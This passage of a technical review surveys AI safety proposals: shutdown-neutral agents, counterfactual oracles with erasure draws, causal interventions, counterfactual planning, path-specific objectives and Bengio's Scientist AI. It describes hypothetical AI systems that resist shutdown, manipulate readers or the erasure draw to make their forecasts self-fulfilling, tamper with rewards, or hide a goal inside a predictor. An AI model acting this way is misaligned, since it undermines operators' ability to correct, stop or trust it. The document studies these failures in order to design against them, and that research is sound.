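Unlike corrective terms, the proposal comes with a training method that researchers have tried. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where each agent could press a button to postpone the end of a run. They reduced the reward when an agent chose a run length it had often chosen before. With two lengths available, repeating the first choice on the second run gives about 5% less than the normal reward, and switching gives about 5% more. They also kept the agent from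 remembering its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

On new grids, these agents collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for the length they chose than ordinary agents did, depending on the learning algorithm. Their choices of length scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 is an even split. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 0.96. A forum post on the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds that the trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down in unfamiliar tests. The grids have no operators who watch the agent and react to it, so the coin-collecting results show that training can produce neutrality about length, but not how well that neutrality lasts when a command responds to the agent's conduct.

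Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent that chooses evenly between a run of two steps and a run of five will keep doing so however many more coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues' measure doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Thornley replies that real agents will never face a choice between two certain lengths, since every option leaves some chance of each, and that Neutrality+ then lets them invest and plan. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because Thornley's own agent steals the $2.

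Thorstad would prefer the agent to treat a request to shut down as information. People seldom ask without a reason, so an agent that cares about the consequences should conclude from the request that carrying on is riskier than it had thought. Such an agent benefits when the command depends on its behaviour, because a random command would give it no information. But the approach works only if the agent already cares about what people want. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their methods for rewards that nobody fully understands, where designers can't assume this. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can stop it by telling it they are unhappy. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

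## Placing the erasure in the model instead of the world

The draw, the seal and the scoring system of a counterfactual oracle exist to produce a few episodes in which nobody reads its answer. If the oracle could calculate what would happen in such an episode, it might need fewer of them, or none. Several researchers have proposed designs like this, which need less special equipment but more trust in a model.

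### A predictor that assumes an erasure

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward or whether a simple sequence predictor would do. Armstrong concluded that the predictor was enough. His predictor receives a series of observations, such as weekly profits, and predicts the next one. Occasionally the system hides a prediction from everyone and adds a special message, e, to the record. For every prediction, the predictor assumes that e comes next in the record and gives its best forecast of the observation that would follow. It learns from the same record, which shows what followed each earlier e.

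This predictor receives no reward, so the designers have no c to keep constant. They still need physical erasures, because the predictor learns from them what e means. Armstrong also requires that the observation after an e have the same probability distribution whatever the prediction was. The original design makes the same assumption about F, so safety still depends on the draw and the seal.

The message does let operators measure how much a prediction influences events. In the company example, the predictor forecasts a profit of 10 if it assumes an erasure and 17.5 if it assumes people will read the forecast. The difference of 7.5 is the profit that publishing the forecast would add.

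Armstrong also describes a version without a message, for an oracle that has a causal model of the world. The oracle chooses the prediction that best fits the next observation, given both that prediction and an erasure. In the two-world example, where an answer of 10 leads to an erasure only if F is 10, this oracle answers 10.

### Observing an erasure and imposing one

The oracle answers 10 because it treats the erasure as evidence about F. An erasure after an answer of 10 has a probability of 0.2 if F is 10 and 0.1 overall, so Bayes' theorem gives

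P(F = 10 | E, o = 10) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a different operation, written do(E), for the effect of forcing an event to happen. The calculation removes every influence on E from the causal model, sets E to "yes", and works out the consequences. A forced erasure is no evidence about F, so F is still equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the best answer is 5.

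An intervention ignores the causes of an erasure but keeps its effects, as the report's earlier examples show:

| Example | Forecast given that an erasure happened | Forecast if something forced an erasure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer steers the draw in the two-world example | 10 | 5 |
| The generator produces more erasures on hot days | 42.5 gigawatts | 41 gigawatts |
| Managers hire consultants after losing a forecast | 9 | 9 |
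| The draw is sound and managers do nothing unusual | 10 | 10 |

Conditioning on an erasure and intervening to force one give the same result if the draw is sound, so the intervention is a safeguard against a faulty draw. Heitzig similarly argues that treating an oracle's own report as evidence and treating it as an intervention give different results only if the predictor models the process that produced the report. Forcing the erasure also works when the oracle knows that none is coming. Conditioning would then mean dividing by zero, but the oracle can still calculate what a forced erasure would do.

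Armstrong extended his approach to AIs that act in the world, and his formula shows how easily conditioning can slip back in. The designers choose a variable b that the AI should not steer, such as whether people read a prediction, and a default action â. The AI then picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(b = β | â) · E(S | b = β, a),

where the sum runs over the possible values β. The AI cannot change the weights, because they come from the default action. But the expected score still treats b as evidence. If the default is a blank answer, all the weight falls on the case in which nobody reads a prediction, and the formula becomes the expected score given an erasure. In the two-world example, the AI would again answer 10.

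### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle with a twin network, a causal diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy. The oracle looks for the answer that would score best against the unread copy. Since no arrow leads from the answer to that copy, the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. The diagram also has no random draw that decides whether the answer is erased, so the oracle cannot use its answer to affect when it is scored.

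Operators can never observe both copies, however, so they cannot give this reward directly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* points to the biased coin as a practical training procedure. The oracle trains on episodes in which the coin came up "reward mode". These episodes are a fair substitute for the unread copy only if the draw is sound, so training still depends on this condition even though the twin network removes it from the definition of the goal.

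The companion paper also gives a rule for reading such diagrams. Once the observations that an optimal agent would ignore are removed, an agent can gain from controlling a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the reward. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses any influence that the diagram leaves out. The paper's example is a *Super Mario* game in which the right sequence of moves makes the machine run arbitrary code, which a player could in principle use to rewrite the reward without finishing the game.

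### Erasures that happen only in planning

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) removes the physical erasure from the design. He was looking for a way to draw indifference methods as diagrams, and made progress once he dropped corrective terms and described an agent with two diagrams instead of one.

1. In the "learning world", which is the real one, the oracle displays its answers on a screen and records what happens. A machine learning system uses the record to build a model of how the world changes after each action.
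2. In the "planning world", which exists only in the computer, the same model predicts what happens when people see a blank screen.
3. The oracle looks for the answer that would best describe the planning world two time steps later.
4. It displays that answer in the real world.

In the planning world, the company from the earlier example makes a profit of 10. The oracle displays 10, people react, and the real profit is 13.

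People can read every answer, and the design has no random draw for the oracle to influence and no ε to choose. Even a leaky storage system gives the oracle no reason to distort its forecast, because its answer has no effect on people in the planning world. Holtman keeps the original design's warning about people who consult a second oracle when the first shows them nothing.

The learned model now has to predict what people do after a blank screen, and Holtman points out that blank screens never occur naturally in the record. Suppose the oracle has always published a forecast of 17.5 for the company, and the profit has always been 17.5. That record is equally consistent with a company that earns 17.5 whatever anyone predicts and one that would earn 10 if nobody predicted anything. If the second description is true but the planner's model matches the first, the planner answers 17.5, the self-fulfilling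 forecast the design should avoid.

Publishing different forecasts would help, but not enough. Forecasts of 10 and 20 lead to profits of 13 and 19, so the learner could work out that the profit is 7 plus 60% of the forecast. With no forecast the company earns 10, but the learner might conclude that it earns 7, which is the profit after a published forecast of zero. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), observation alone does not in general determine the effect of an intervention. When the data and the causal assumptions leave several answers open, statisticians can often give only a range.

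Holtman offers two ways to fill the gap. The first is to bring back random erasures as experiments for the learner. These erasures don't supply the oracle's incentive, so a small ε slows learning but no longer strengthens the incentive to leak. A faulty draw would still spoil the data. If past answers of 10 led to erasures only when F was 10, the model would learn that an erased answer of 10 means F is 10, and the planner would answer 10 without any motive to manipulate the draw.

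The other way is to use old episodes in which people asked about something else and so learned nothing about the present question. This requires erasing no answers, and it avoids the problem of annoyed managers hiring consultants after an erasure. But people's reasons for choosing a question can bias the data. If managers ask about profits mainly in bad years, the episodes without a profit forecast come mainly from good years, and the model will be too optimistic unless it corrects for that.

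### The right variable and the right agent

Even with accurate data, designers have to choose which part of the causal model to replace. Suppose they force the screen to be blank in a model where a trading program reads the stored answer directly. If the program affects profits as strongly as human readers do, the oracle's best answer is 17.5 again. Holtman avoids this by making the whole action blank in his planning world, so the answer has no other route to the outcome. Removing the oracle from the model entirely would also cause errors, because the forecast would then be for a company that had never relied on an oracle and might have hired its own analysts.

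The system also has to use the intervention. Holtman's planner is an explicit program that maximises a written objective, so only the world model is learned. It is harder to trust that a single network trained on the whole task will use the intervention. Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that "knows" the framework it is in, because its designers either built it for that framework or trained it there.

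If no answer could influence the draw during training, a network that treats an erasure as evidence and a network that answers as if the erasure were forced give the same answers and receive the same updates. Their answers differ only when an answer can influence the draw, in which case one answers 10 and the other 5. The difficulty is similar to the one with true and computed loss.

### Objectives that leave out a path

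An answer can affect its score along two paths. It enters the comparison with the outcome directly, and it can change the outcome through its readers. In the forum discussion of the original design, one participant proposed rewarding the oracle only for the direct path, which statisticians call the natural direct effect. If F₀ is the outcome after a blank answer, this is

E[S(F₀, o)] − E[S(F₀, blank)].

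The second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by forecasting F₀. To collect data, the proposer would give random answers and decide at random whether people read them. The proposer thought a random answer would practically never be dangerous, so the zero rewards and the shutdown were unnecessary. The random decision is still an erasure draw, and it has to be sound for the data to show F₀. But a sound draw is much easier to get when the answers are random and no oracle is trying to influence the draw.

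*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same idea to agents in general. The designers mark a part of the environment as delicate, meaning that the agent should have no reason to control it. They choose a baseline action and the paths along which an action's effects count. The agent then uses a modified causal model to compute how much better a candidate action does than the baseline along those paths. This is meant to remove what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can raise its utility by influencing a particular variable.

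The method removes the incentive even if the environment still offers one, so an answer that leaks does less harm than in the original design. But it covers only the paths in the designers' diagram. Suppose they block the path from the text of the answer to its readers but treat the oracle's running time as a background fact. If traders sell after long runs, the oracle can still make the price more predictable by running longer. The designers still have to find the same leaks as in the original design so that they can include them in the diagram.

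### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain a fixed set of data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Training changes only the system's internal parameters and gives no reward for anything that happens in the world.

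A question can include the erasure by asking this system to assume that its output has no effect, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. Bengio and his collaborators discuss a weakness in their proposal. If the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, its probability is zero, so the conditional probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden agent inside the system could then choose whichever answer suited it. They suggest rejecting questions whose assumptions are too improbable.

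That filter could reject the erasure assumption. If people have read every past output, the system may assign a probability near zero to the next one going unread. If operators actually deleted one output in 100 unread, the assumption would have a probability of about 0.01. A modest number of physical erasures would therefore still be useful, even if no reward depended on them.

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had made the intervention explicit by training their Predictor to answer questions of the form "how likely is y if the system publishes the forecast q?", which treat publication as a forced event. The Predictor can predict the effects of its forecasts, but those effects are never used as a training signal during the same run. If operators later record what happened, they can add the records to the data only for a future run. To teach the Predictor how publication affects outcomes, the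 developers could deliberately set up small cases in which a forecast changes the outcome and add the results to the data.

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all pass this test, and the Scaffold chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit. A rule favoring less harm would select 10%. The Scaffold also compares each forecast with publishing nothing, which is an erasure inside the model. If the chance of a bank run is 62% without a forecast, publishing 90% multiplies the odds of a run by about 5.5. The system would withhold that forecast if the limit on the increase in odds were any lower than this.

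The resulting system openly steers events, because choosing 10% helps to prevent a bank run, but it does so through code that people can inspect rather than through a motive that training might have produced. Heitzig would remove even this choice by reporting a range that always includes the forecast for the case in which the oracle gives no answer. In this example the range would run from 62% to 90%, provided that people's reaction to a range stays within their reactions to the single forecasts inside it. Both proposals therefore need an estimate of what happens when people hear nothing. Heitzig leaves open how to get such estimates when outcomes are observed only for the report the oracle actually makes.

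Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on the requirement that training ignore the effects of published forecasts, rather than on an assumption about the draw. This requirement rules out the common engineering practice of choosing between saved versions of the network by how accurate each was after release, which would reward self-fulfilling forecasts.

They also state the requirement mathematically. If two futures are interchangeable according to the system's starting beliefs, swapping them should not change how training treats a Predictor. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published probability between 25% and 75% comes true. A Predictor that meets the same condition cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it could push the number towards zero, since swapping up and down leaves zero where it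 is.

Their safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. To show why the share should be small, they imagine a chatbot safety filter that must make 10,000 specific mistakes to cause a disaster. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but the illustration does, and this is its weak point because one shared misjudgement about a type of risk could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

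In practice, designers cannot compute either quantity directly. Testers could prove that the share is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. The requirement on training is also hard to verify from a system's behaviour, so designers have to establish it from how they built the system, as they do with an erasure draw.

The paper does not cover data that somebody chose to steer the Predictor, so a hostile party that controls the record remains a threat. Its guarantee also covers only one Predictor, and it leaves several interacting Predictors to future work. Two groups that publish forecasts for the same company would still have to deal with each other's influence.
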